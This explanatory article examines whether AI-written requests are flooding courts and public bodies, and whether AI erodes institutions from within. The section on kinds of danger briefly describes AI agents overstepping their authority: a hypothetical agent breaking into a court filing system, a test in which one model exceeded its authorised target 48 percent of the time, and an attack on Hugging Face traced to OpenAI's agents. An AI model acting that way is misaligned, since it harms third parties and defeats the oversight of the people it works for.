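# Whether AI could overwhelm existing institutions, and which AI dangers should come first

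## What institutions do and what it would mean to overwhelm them

Researchers in law, economics and AI safety disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could overwhelm the institutions through which people settle disputes, choose governments and raise taxes. These institutions developed when a written argument required hours of work or a lawyer's fee, expert advice came from human experts, and a state could do little without clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. AI systems now supply much of the writing and some of the advice at almost no cost. Some researchers expect courts and agencies to fall behind, or to keep up only by changing in ways that make people stop trusting them. Others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and institutions to adjust along the way. This dispute is part of a larger one about which AI dangers governments, companies and researchers should deal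 with first, since overloaded courts compete for attention with AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that their makers cannot control.

### Rules and players

In *Institutions* (1991), the economist Douglass North gave a standard definition of institutions: "the humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". Some of these constraints are formal, such as constitutions, laws and property rights. Others are informal, such as customs and codes of conduct. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), North compared institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players. Organisations, such as city councils, trade unions and regulatory agencies, are groups of people who pursue a common purpose within the rules.

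An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a legislature or a tax system, that people accept as a way to decide or coordinate. Everyday speech doesn't clearly separate institutions from organisations. "The court" may mean the organisation made up of the judges and clerks who work in a particular building. It may also mean the institution, under which someone with a grievance can put it before a neutral person who hears both sides, gives reasons and issues an order that the loser obeys. The institution would survive even if every judge and clerk retired. Likewise, an election is a set of rules and roles (who may vote, who counts, when the loser concedes), while the parties and the electoral commission are organisations. A tax system consists of duties to declare and pay, rates and rights of appeal, and the organisation that runs it is a revenue agency.

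Some scholars draw the boundary elsewhere. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two law professors at Boston University, names the rule of law, higher education and a free press as the institutions at stake. A draft of the article classes courts and schools as organisations inside the institutions of law and education. The label matters little, as long as one remembers that an office can be in trouble while the rules and roles remain in place.

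According to North, institutions exist to create order and reduce uncertainty in exchange. A builder will start work for a stranger because a court can enforce the contract. Specifying what is exchanged and enforcing the agreement still costs money, and North cites his earlier work with John Wallis, which found that this "transaction sector" accounted for 45 percent of US gross national product in 1970. These costs depend on technology as well as on the rules, so a rule whose wording stays the same can work quite differently once a machine lowers the cost of using it.

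North thought that formal rules mostly serve the people who had the bargaining power to write them. Showing that AI disrupts an institution is therefore not enough to show harm, which also depends on who relied on the institution and for what.

### What an institution needs

Capacity is the amount of work an institution can do properly in a given time with the staff, money and authority it has. For the US federal courts, it is close to fixed in the short run. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) points out that only an act of Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and that the courts cannot refuse cases wholesale. Friction, meaning the time, money and skill a person needs to make a request, has kept demand in line. Americans have had a statutory right to conduct their own federal case since 1789, yet for two decades the share of non-prisoner civil cases with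 a self-represented (pro se) litigant held steady at about 11 percent. The likely reason is that a federal complaint requires a $405 fee, a correct basis for the court's jurisdiction and alleged facts strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

An institution also needs legitimacy, which means that people accept its decisions even when they lose. A vote count settles who governs only if the defeated candidate accepts the result. Hartzog and Silbey describe legitimacy as belief in an institution's mission and competence, and they require it of people inside the institution as well as outside. By that standard, it is as serious a problem for a court when its judges stop believing in their work as when the public does. A reviewer of their article on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, writes that polls show public trust in institutions falling year after year, so low trust today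 is not in itself evidence about AI.

Hartzog and Silbey call the ability to evolve and adapt the real power of institutions. North was more pessimistic. He thought that rules change in small steps, that most societies in history got "stuck" with rules that blocked their growth, and that a society's accumulated experience won't necessarily equip it to solve new problems. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these descriptions fits a given court or agency.

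Finally, an institution needs the cooperation of the people who staff it and pay for it. A tax system depends on inspectors who come to work, employers who report wages, and millions of households that file more or less honestly without being inspected. This dependence gives ordinary people some leverage. If North is right that formal rules serve those with bargaining power, then one reason a government's rules serve ordinary people at all is that it needs their work and money.

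### What AI systems can do unaided

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot is a language model that people use by typing messages to it. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to pursue a goal a person gives it. The model picks a step, such as opening a file or clicking on a web page, and software carries out the step and returns the result. The model then picks the next step, and this continues until the job is done or the agent needs a person's approval. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes agents that interpret the pixels on a screen and operate a virtual mouse and keyboard, so they can use a government website built for people.

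In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Dealing with public offices requires less capability than that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, shows the model filling in a Form 1040, the main US income-tax return. Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* reports that an agent belonging to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, found a mistake in a letter to local government without prompting and drafted the correction.

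The research figures are OpenAI's estimates about its own product, and they vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar company data to argue that agents do far worse on real work than forecasts built on benchmarks imply. The dispute over how well agents perform matters less for a court or a benefits office than for a research laboratory, because even a poorly written form or complaint can take a clerk hours to process.

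### Four ways to overwhelm an institution

Each of the four needs can give way, and each does so differently.

An institution can receive more work than it can do. Shah and Levy found that the self-represented share of civil cases in the federal courts rose from 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. By the middle of that year, the number of docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) that these cases generated in their first 180 days was 158 percent above the earlier average. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found nearly the same rise among plaintiffs, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent, using about 2.8 million filings. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone got the tools at once and there is no group of litigants without them for comparison.

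An institution can also lose the qualities that made people accept its decisions. If a judge signs a language model's draft judgment because it reads well, the order may be as correct as the one the judge would have written. But the losing side expected a person to weigh their case and answer for the result. If they learn that nobody weighed it, they have less reason to comply. Hartzog and Silbey think this kind of damage is inherent in the design of AI systems, which in their view erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another.

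AI can change faster than institutions can make rules for it. If a tax authority had opened a consultation in September 2026 on whether an AI agent may complete and submit a return, with GPT-6 Astra in mind, officials might well have still been reading the replies when OpenAI launched that model's successor on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The new version would make a rule obsolete only if the rule depended on the older model being unable to do something that the new one can. How often that happens depends on how fast AI is really improving, which is disputed.

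Finally, an institution can stop depending on people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population educated, healthy and in work. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the work and the firms that owned them paid most of the tax. This is a projection, as no country has reached that point. It would also be an unusual way for an institution to be overwhelmed, because the tax system might run better than ever, with more revenue and fewer errors, while the public lost its leverage over the government.

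Fixing one of these problems can cause another. A court short of capacity could clear its backlog by letting a model draft orders, but that would create a legitimacy problem. Higher fees would protect judges' time but hurt the people with the least money, many of whom could not use the court before AI made it easier.

### Strain, failure and replacement

"Overwhelmed" can describe a bad year or the end of an institution, and writers on AI do not always make clear which they mean.

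An institution under strain still does its job, but more slowly, at greater cost or less well. The federal courts are an example. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases were not ending any sooner, so more filings probably mean more open cases per judge, but the courts still decide them. Some of the added load also comes from the courts working as Congress intended in 1789, since people are using a right that had been too hard to exercise.

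An institution fails when it stops doing its job or when people no longer accept the outcome. Shah and Levy open their paper with the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that received about five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023. The magazine attributed the surge to language models and temporarily closed to submissions because its editors could not read them all. It survived, but for a while people could no longer send in a story and have an editor look at it. A magazine can close its inbox and later hire more editors, but a federal court cannot refuse filings or add judges on its own authority, so the same pressure would have to lead to other problems there, such as years of delay or a cursory reading of each complaint.

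In replacement, the job still gets done, but something else does it. Suppose online marketplaces and insurers settled nearly all small disputes with their own AI systems, and people stopped taking those disputes to court. The courts would stay open, and their backlog might even shrink. Strain shows up in official statistics and failure usually makes the news, but replacement can look like an improvement in the statistics, and it can happen without strain or failure coming first. Whether it would be a loss depends on the points North raised about who writes the new rules and whom they serve. A cheap private settlement may be better for a customer than a court she could never afford, but she has no vote on how the marketplace decides disputes.

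### Three kinds of danger, and what it means to put one first

AI could harm an institution, such as a court, through misuse, through loss of control, or through the combined effect of many ordinary uses.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. For example, a man with a grudge might have a model write two hundred baseless lawsuits against his former employer. In that case there is a culprit whom the court can sanction.

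Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them and cannot easily be stopped or corrected. A litigant might ask an agent to find out how her case is going, and the agent might reach a login page and break into the court's filing system, which she never asked it to do. A single overreach that someone notices and stops is not full loss of control, but it is the kind of behaviour that worries people about more capable systems. In a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards it has in public use. OpenAI, which built the test, reports 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

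The third kind of harm is cumulative and can occur without anyone doing wrong or any system malfunctioning. If thousands of people with honest grievances each use a chatbot to draft one lawful complaint, the judge cannot read them all. Shah and Levy attribute the change they measured to many individuals acting independently in their own interest, and Hartzog and Silbey argue that the damage they foresee results from people using AI as its makers designed it. Punishing wrongdoers does not address this kind of harm, and neither does making the model more obedient, since it is already doing what its users ask. The remedies are changes to the institution's fees, procedures and staffing.

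The three can occur together. An agent that someone deploys to commit a crime may go further than the criminal wanted, and a court overloaded with honest complaints will be slower to deal with the man's two hundred lawsuits.

Prioritising a danger means giving it scarce money, staff, law-making time or research effort before other dangers. If Congress spends its session on new judgeships, it has less time for a statute on dangerous models. A danger's priority also depends on more than its size. Someone can believe that loss of control is by far the gravest danger and still pay for court clerks first, if she thinks another million dollars would achieve little against loss of control but a good deal for the courts. Experts' rankings of dangers therefore depend partly on whether they were asked about severity, likelihood or the best use of the next dollar.

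OpenAI gave safety work higher priority in 2026. According to the company, the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly through new hires and partly through transfers from other work. Growth picked up after the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. An incident with a clear date and victim can move people between teams within weeks. Harms that build up gradually seldom include such an incident. For example, the share of federal cases involving people who represent themselves rose over about three years.

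## The case that public bodies are being overloaded with AI-written requests

Suppose a benefits office cuts a man's payments and he thinks the decision is wrong. On his own, he has to work out which rule the office applied, find the deadline for an objection and write a letter that an official can follow. Many people in his position give up. With a chatbot, he can photograph the decision, type two sentences about his circumstances and get an eight-page objection with legal citations in about a minute. The official who receives it still has to read eight pages, look up the citations and send a reasoned answer.

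The expense and effort of writing such letters used to keep their number down to what offices could handle. Economists commonly model a person as filing a request when the expected gain is greater than the money and effort it takes to ask. If the man has a 5 percent chance of recovering €1,000, his objection is worth €50 to him. He wouldn't pay a lawyer €300 to write it, but he would spend a minute on it. He doesn't take the official's time into account. When asking takes almost no money or effort, weak claims become worth filing, and so do strong claims for small sums and strong claims by people who could never have written the letter themselves.

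Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in either the number of requests or their length or complexity. They accept that people don't weigh effort against gain as rationally as the model implies, since stigma and confusion keep many from claiming money they are legally entitled to. Across a population, though, demand tends to rise when asking gets easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, for instance, reports increased by 33 percent. Some governments know that inconvenience holds down claims and leave it in place, and their budgets may depend on it. The UK Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of entitled people who have claimed in the past.

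### What a 7 percent rise does to a queue

A modest increase in the total caseload can matter because it may reflect a much larger increase in self-represented cases. In a simplified example, 89 of 100 federal civil cases have lawyers and 11 are self-represented. If the 89 stay the same while the self-represented share grows to 16.8 percent, as it did in the US federal courts, the new total is 89 ÷ 0.832, or about 107. Self-represented cases have grown by almost two thirds, but the whole caseload by only 7 percent.

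In the simplest model of a court's queue, cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go before a single judge in order of arrival. The mean time from filing to decision is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). For a court that can decide 100 cases a month and receives 90, that is a tenth of a month, or about three days. If arrivals rise by 7 percent, it becomes 1 ÷ (100 − 96.3) of a month, or about eight days, which is 2.7 times as long. The judge works as fast as before, but cases come in bunches, and the spare capacity for clearing them has shrunk from 10 cases a month to 3.7. If a court with the same capacity started with only 50 cases a month, the same percentage rise would lengthen the mean time by less than 8 percent.

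Another 7 percent would bring arrivals to 103 a month. The formula would no longer apply, because the queue would never settle to an average length. The backlog would grow by three cases a month until arrivals fell or capacity rose. Longer filings can have the same effect as more filings. If each case took the judge 10 percent longer, the court could decide only 91 a month and would fall behind even with 96 arrivals.

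Real courts have many judges and fixed timetables, and they can spend less time on a case, so the example isn't a forecast for them. The increase in the federal courts was larger than 7 percent, with Shah and Levy putting total civil filings in fiscal year 2025 at 14.4 percent, or about 31,000 cases, above their average before AI. Self-represented cases made up 59 percent of the growth, so cases with lawyers increased too. Yet the share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its 2015 to 2019 range. Either the courts had more spare capacity than the imaginary one, or judges gave each case less attention. Court records list filings and dates but not judges' hours, so they can't show which.

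### Why AI is the main suspect in the federal courts

Shah and Levy analyzed records of more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases since fiscal year 2005 and 46 million docket entries. The new self-represented litigants were nearly all plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 19,705 cases a year between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly rarer. The growth therefore came from people who decided to sue, a decision that easier drafting should affect.

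People representing themselves also started the kinds of lawsuit in which most of the work is writing. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before chatbots existed. In the types where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, the self-represented share climbed steeply after 2022. It barely moved in the others, such as patent and product-liability cases, many of which require expert witnesses and long exchanges of evidence. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases in the first group had 24.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.4, while the figure for the second group stayed at about 19. A local change of rules cannot explain the rise, because in all but six states there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

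Shah and Levy looked for AI-written text by running a commercial detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent of those from 2023, 3.5 percent from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026. The complaints came from a public archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents, so the sample has too few self-represented cases. The 18 percent includes complaints written by lawyers, and the share among people without lawyers may well be higher.

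Shah and Levy acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the increase, and that another nationwide change after 2022 could have had a similar effect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests two possibilities. One is economic hardship, as US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The other is reduced federal enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation, which left people to bring such cases themselves.

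Hardship explains the federal figures less well than it seems to, because people sued by credit-card companies are defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. The two sides also disagree about the last recession. Georgetown Law finds a 42 percent rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012 in Shah and Levy's own data, whereas Shah and Levy cite earlier research in which the self-represented share stayed steady throughout. The retreat from enforcement is a better explanation, since it would produce plaintiffs, and the largest yearly jump came in 2025. It could account for some of that jump but not for the start of the trend, because the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4 to 14.5 percent in fiscal year 2024, before the change of administration.

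Georgetown Law also distrusts the detector, partly because the benchmark that Shah and Levy rely on did not include legal text and partly because such tools tend to flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The single hit among 800 older complaints answers much of this, since those were legal documents from before chatbots came into wide use. The detector could still miss AI text that someone has reworded, but in that case the true share is above 18 percent. (The response also treats all 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented litigants, which they are not.)

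### Eighty-four surges in eleven jurisdictions

To find out whether other public bodies were seeing similar surges, Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to freedom-of-information (FOI) requests. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that AI might be affecting. They then used further model calls to gather evidence on each service and recommend whether to keep it, and a researcher checked the recommendations. A service was included only if there was a plausible way for AI to make its requests easier to produce, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

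In 58 of the 84 cases, government officials themselves pointed to AI. In 87 percent, people had a language model write text and then handled the rest of the process by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites. Requests were longer or more complicated in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Most of the people involved were acting in good faith, but exceptions included AI-generated medical certificates in Brazilian claims for disability benefit and organised mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

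Schmitz and colleagues argue that anyone who rejects AI as the explanation has to suppose that officials in many countries and services made the same mistake independently. But their judgments may not be independent, because officials read the same news about chatbots, and those with a growing backlog have a motive to blame something outside their control. The collection can't show whether they are right, because it includes only cases with a statement blaming AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases come with yearly figures, and some increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of any increase AI caused. The evidence that requests have become longer is probably better than the evidence that AI has increased their number, since a clerk can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with ten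 short boxes.

They also drew up a risk matrix, which rates a service by how likely flooding is and how much harm it would do. Flooding is more likely where capable AI is cheap and widely available, the service accepts requests that software can submit, applying used to take a lot of effort, and success brings money. It does more harm where staff have to process each request by hand, the law requires a full answer to every one, or the budget assumes that most entitled people won't apply. A claim for a tax refund that used to require an accountant would rate high for both likelihood and harm. An application that requires a visit in person would rate low, because an AI agent can't attend. On this reasoning, courts and tax authorities are the most exposed. Nobody has tested whether the matrix predicts which services get flooded, so for now it is a set of informed guesses.

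### Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom

German social courts come close to a natural test of the argument about friction. People can bring disputes over welfare benefits, health insurance and similar entitlements without a court fee or a lawyer, so the main obstacle was the writing. According to Berliner Abendblatt's *Antragsflut* (2026), a news-agency report, ordinary claims rose by 10 percent in 2025, to more than 263,500, while urgent applications rose by 47 percent, to almost 40,000. The increase has since accelerated in some places. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications rose from 1,495 in the first half of 2025 to 3,083 in the first half of 2026, and ordinary claims grew by 21 percent, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026).

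Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so people with ordinary claims wait longer. A woman who filed a claim about her disability support, with or without a chatbot, is delayed because hundreds of later applications go ahead of hers. Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court for Lower Saxony and Bremen, told Haufe that this was already happening and that AI was mostly responsible. She described filings full of general law that said little about the claimant's own situation, which usually decides a benefits case. *Bürgergeld-Klagewelle durch KI*, an account of the Federal Social Court's annual press conference, mentions an application of 4,500 pages.

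Other causes also contribute. Markus Hau, a judge and spokesman for the Berlin-Brandenburg higher social court, attributed part of a 28 percent increase to AI but also mentioned tougher sanctions on unemployed people, according to UA.News' *Germany's social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026), which relays a Deutsche Welle report. Schmitz himself, in Berliner Abendblatt, called causation extremely hard to establish. The social courts had been reducing their backlog before the surge, cutting pending cases by more than a quarter, from over 445,000 at the end of 2017 to 325,000 at the end of 2024. The Federal Social Court received 5 percent more cases in 2025 but still reduced its number of unfinished cases by about a fifth.

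In Australia, the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, has seen a larger rise over a longer period. It used to receive slightly more than 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 the next year, and expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said that AI was "the only reasonable inference" as the main cause and that the commission's performance had started to slip despite efforts to add capacity. Tomlinson and Meers quote him at length in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* but are not persuaded that anyone has yet shown where, or how far, AI is responsible. They want to know what AI changes for a would-be litigant. A chatbot might tell a dismissed worker that she has a case, or it might only write up a case she already meant to bring. A tribunal could reduce the writing work with a better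 form, but it could not, and arguably should not, stop workers from finding out their rights.

The British evidence is more staff testimony than counts. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*, citing the *Guardian*, quotes a caseworker for a Labour member of parliament who said that half the emails her office receives are "some form of AI". The article also describes a complaint about 200 pages long. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information (FOI) law, issued advice in May 2026 after public authorities reported more numerous and more complex requests, some of which misquoted the law (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*, 2026). Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service gives a similar account of complaints about banks. Some recorded increases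 are modest. The MJ, a local-government magazine, reports that FOI requests rose by 6 percent at Telford & Wrekin Council and 7 percent at Merton.

Complaints about English councils have grown much faster. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?*, complaints about benefits and tax are up 65 percent, housing complaints 46 percent and complaints about children's services 41 percent. The ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributes the increase to service failures and a deepening loss of public confidence, not to AI. Both explanations can be true of the same complaint. A family that has waited two years for a school place has a real grievance, but a chatbot may be the reason they took it to the ombudsman.

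### How many of the new claims have merit

If most of the new claims are hopeless, they waste public bodies' scarce time, but if most are sound, public bodies coped before only because people with good claims stayed away. There is an economic reason to expect the new claims to be weaker on average, since the best ones were worth bringing even when it was expensive. But this assumes that people with strong cases could always find the money and skill to bring them, which campaigners for access to justice deny.

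The federal courts offer some evidence. Shah and Levy found that the number of self-represented cases ending within 180 days roughly doubled, from about 2,000 a quarter before AI to more than 4,000 by mid-2025. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and dismissals by a judge from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Roughly one in four of the additional cases ended in a settlement, slightly more than the share before AI. Outright wins remained below 1 percent. On these figures, the average quality of self-represented cases has hardly changed, and many more people are getting something from a lawsuit, though many more are also getting nothing. Georgetown Law objects to calling this a "burden" and points out that self-represented litigants now lose less often and settle more often than before.

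Settlements and dismissals are imperfect measures of merit. A company may pay a small sum to end a bad claim, and a judge may dismiss a good one because the plaintiff filed it in the wrong court. The figures also combine people who used AI with people who did not. Cohen-Sasson tried to separate them by using features of style to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to write. These made up an estimated 13.9 percent of recent civil rights and similar complaints that did not use a standard form. They contained more legal citations than the others, but judges dismissed them more often, they ended at earlier stages, and they did not win more often.

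This doesn't necessarily contradict Shah and Levy, because poor results among a seventh of complaints can easily disappear in an average over all of them. It also doesn't show that the chatbot made the cases worse. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), another version of the study, reports that the flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who might have done just as badly in their own words or might never have filed. The poor results do suggest that a complaint can look professional without being any stronger in law. A judge then has to read further to discover that it has no merit, whereas the weaknesses of a handwritten page used to be obvious.

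The evidence from Germany is limited to impressions. WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen* reports that Julia Pfeffer, a social-court judge who speaks for the judges' association in Hesse, said AI often seems to advise people to sue when the law gives them little hope. She also acknowledged that citizens find it easier to pursue their rights. The president of the Federal Social Court, Christine Fuchsloch, sees the shortage of lawyers who specialise in social law as part of the cause. Many people who use a chatbot in these courts could not have found a lawyer to tell them that their case was weak.

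### Who loses from fees, page limits and AI screening

Public bodies can discourage requests or increase their capacity to handle them. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most flooding and think services are unlikely to collapse, mainly because governments have got through earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns on proposed regulations, with fees, identity checks and limits on access. Officials can introduce these within weeks, sometimes during a surge. Japan blocked submissions from certain internet addresses to a public consultation on energy policy, and Australia considered bringing back fees for FOI requests. Schmitz and colleagues base their prediction on history and theory, and did not measure whether the responses in their 84 cases worked. They also expect that quick measures will often make services harder to use for people who are poor, vulnerable or unfamiliar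 with computers.

In Germany, Hesse's justice minister, Christian Heinz, has suggested a €15 fee for urgent applications to the social courts. Someone with a 5 percent chance of winning €1,000 would still file, since the claim is worth €50 on average. Someone certain to win €10 would not, unless the court refunded the fee. The fee would therefore discourage small claims more than weak ones. It would most discourage people with no money, and these courts hear disputes over subsistence benefits. A higher fee would stop more weak claims but also more sound ones. Heinz also raised the possibility of charging court costs to people whose case had little chance. This would target weak claims more directly, but it would also deter people who can't judge their own chances, and a wrong guess would hurt the poorest most.

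VdK, a German association that campaigns for people who depend on social benefits, opposes both fees and compulsory lawyers. Its representative Holger Lange instead proposes limiting claims to a few pages, as the European Court of Human Rights does, and offering online forms with clear questions, Bindra reports in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*. Most chatbot users would lose little, because a chatbot can shorten a text as easily as it can pad one. The changes would be harder on people with complicated histories who don't know which facts matter, and on anyone who finds an online form harder than a letter. Page limits also don't reduce the number of claims, so a court that receives twice as many short ones may be no better off.

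Identity checks let a service cap the number of requests per person, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems for the most exposed services. A cap doesn't help when a thousand people send one request each, which is closer to what is happening in the federal courts. Identity checks also shut out people without valid documents.

Public bodies can also use AI to handle the requests they receive. In a quarter of the 84 cases, the public body had introduced AI tools in response, mostly for one step, such as sorting public comments. Baden-Württemberg is developing an assistant that will structure and summarise long filings for judges, and selected social courts will test it from next year. The law requires a human to decide each case. The president of the social court in Potsdam told Deutsche Welle that judges can't simply use the tools now on the market, because the files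 contain confidential medical data and the tools are not internal to the courts. In the United States, current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing this guidance, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to a new lower court that would sort them mostly with AI.

AI screening harms people whose cases the software misreads. If a summary omits the sentence in which a claimant mentions her epilepsy, the judge may never see it and she may never learn why she lost. Human readers miss things too, but one faulty program can repeat the same omission in thousands of files. Screening for signs of AI authorship would be worse, because it would cast suspicion on people who needed help with writing and on non-native speakers who had no help. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum seriously doubts both the accuracy of automated decisions and the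 public's willingness to accept them. AI screening could also encourage longer filings, since parties would have less reason to be brief if judges used AI to read more. In the federal courts, cases with lawyers already generate 23 percent more docket entries in their first 180 days than before AI, so both sides are writing more.

A few public bodies are trying to reduce the work without making it harder to submit a request or complaint. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) gives agencies a prompt to pass on to complainants. It tells the chatbot to write a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice and to state what they want to happen. Nobody has to pay or prove anything, and the agency has less to read. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues for fixing problems collectively. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people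 make FOI requests in public, so that one answer can serve everyone with the same question. It would like ombudsmen to use complaints similarly, by finding faults that many people share and having the agency correct each one once.

The federal court in Vermont received about 45 cases a year from people representing themselves until 2022, and 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs had applied to the US immigration service for a green card or another benefit and were asking a judge to order the agency to decide. Some had waited two years or more. A widely shared guide on Reddit advised having Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. A fee or a page limit would have spared the court some of the work but left the applicants waiting. Most of them would have had no reason to sue if the immigration service had decided their applications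 on time.

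## The case that AI weakens institutions from within

Some public bodies have responded to AI-written requests by adopting AI tools themselves. Hartzog and Silbey argue that this endangers an institution even if the tools work and nobody abuses them. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

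They argue that a court, a university or a newspaper depends on experienced people passing on what they know, on decisions going through stages at which someone can object, and on the people involved trusting one another enough to cooperate. Current AI systems encourage people to stop practising their skills, skip the stages at which objections arise, and consult software instead of colleagues. Most offices will use the systems this way because they want to save time and money. Ordinary use is therefore harmful, and the harm grows as use spreads.

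Hartzog and Silbey use the idea of an affordance to connect a system's design to the way people use it. An affordance is a property of an object that suggests how to use it. A coffee mug's design encourages people to lift it and drink. A chatbot that accepts any request and returns finished prose encourages people to hand over the whole task. Hartzog and Silbey therefore reject the common defence that AI is a neutral tool.

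An affordance makes a use likely but doesn't guarantee it. Hartzog and Silbey need the stronger claim that nearly everyone will use AI in the ways its design encourages. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which a bureaucracy would use AI only where particular people remain accountable and staff can check that the system works. They answer that organisations under pressure to cut costs or finish quickly tend to weaken such safeguards, and that resisting the temptation forever would take superhuman willpower. This claim about incentives could be true of only some offices.

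### A tax bill that nobody can explain

Hartzog and Silbey ask the reader to imagine getting a bill for $100,000 in back taxes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, with a claim on the reader's home and earnings until the debt is paid. When the reader objects, the agency replies that its new AI system has found many such debts. Nobody knows exactly how the system arrived at this one, but the agency assumes the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors.

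Even if the figure is right, the taxpayer can't dispute reasons she never receives, and nobody can tell whether a neighbour in the same position would get the same bill. The agency also loses a chance to notice a bad rule, because an examiner who had to write down which deduction failed, and why, might have seen that the rule made no sense for this taxpayer. Hartzog and Silbey say that AI "short-circuits" a decision when it removes such moments of reflection and dispute.

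The tax bill is a hypothetical example, but the paper also cites a real case from the Netherlands, where an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud and left them without recourse. The case shows that this harm is possible, but not that it is inevitable. A tax agency could use software to flag suspicious returns and require an examiner to explain the grounds for each bill before it is sent. Whether this would help depends on whether the examiner checks the software's findings or just approves them.

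Another of their examples is DOGE, the Trump administration's "Department of Government Efficiency", which used AI to analyse government data. They write that automated systems replaced staff who had been in a position to resist questionable decisions. DOGE was a deliberate campaign to cut and centralise, so it is hard to tell how much difference AI made. The example is also poor evidence about offices that adopt AI with better intentions.

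Hartzog and Silbey also argue that software has nothing to lose and so no reason to defy an order. They contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error. But Petrov was working with an automated warning system, so his example supports a more modest conclusion than theirs, which is that a person should keep the authority to overrule the machine.

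### A university that stops passing on skill

Academics learn to tell good work from bad by producing their own and having others criticise it. A student who gets a chatbot to write her essay misses the practice, and a young researcher who relies on its summaries may never learn which papers are weak. Hartzog and Silbey also expect research to drift towards questions that have numerical answers, at the expense of the humanities. Teachers who delegate their work to AI risk losing their students' respect, and the article mentions a dispute at Northeastern University over a professor's use of ChatGPT.

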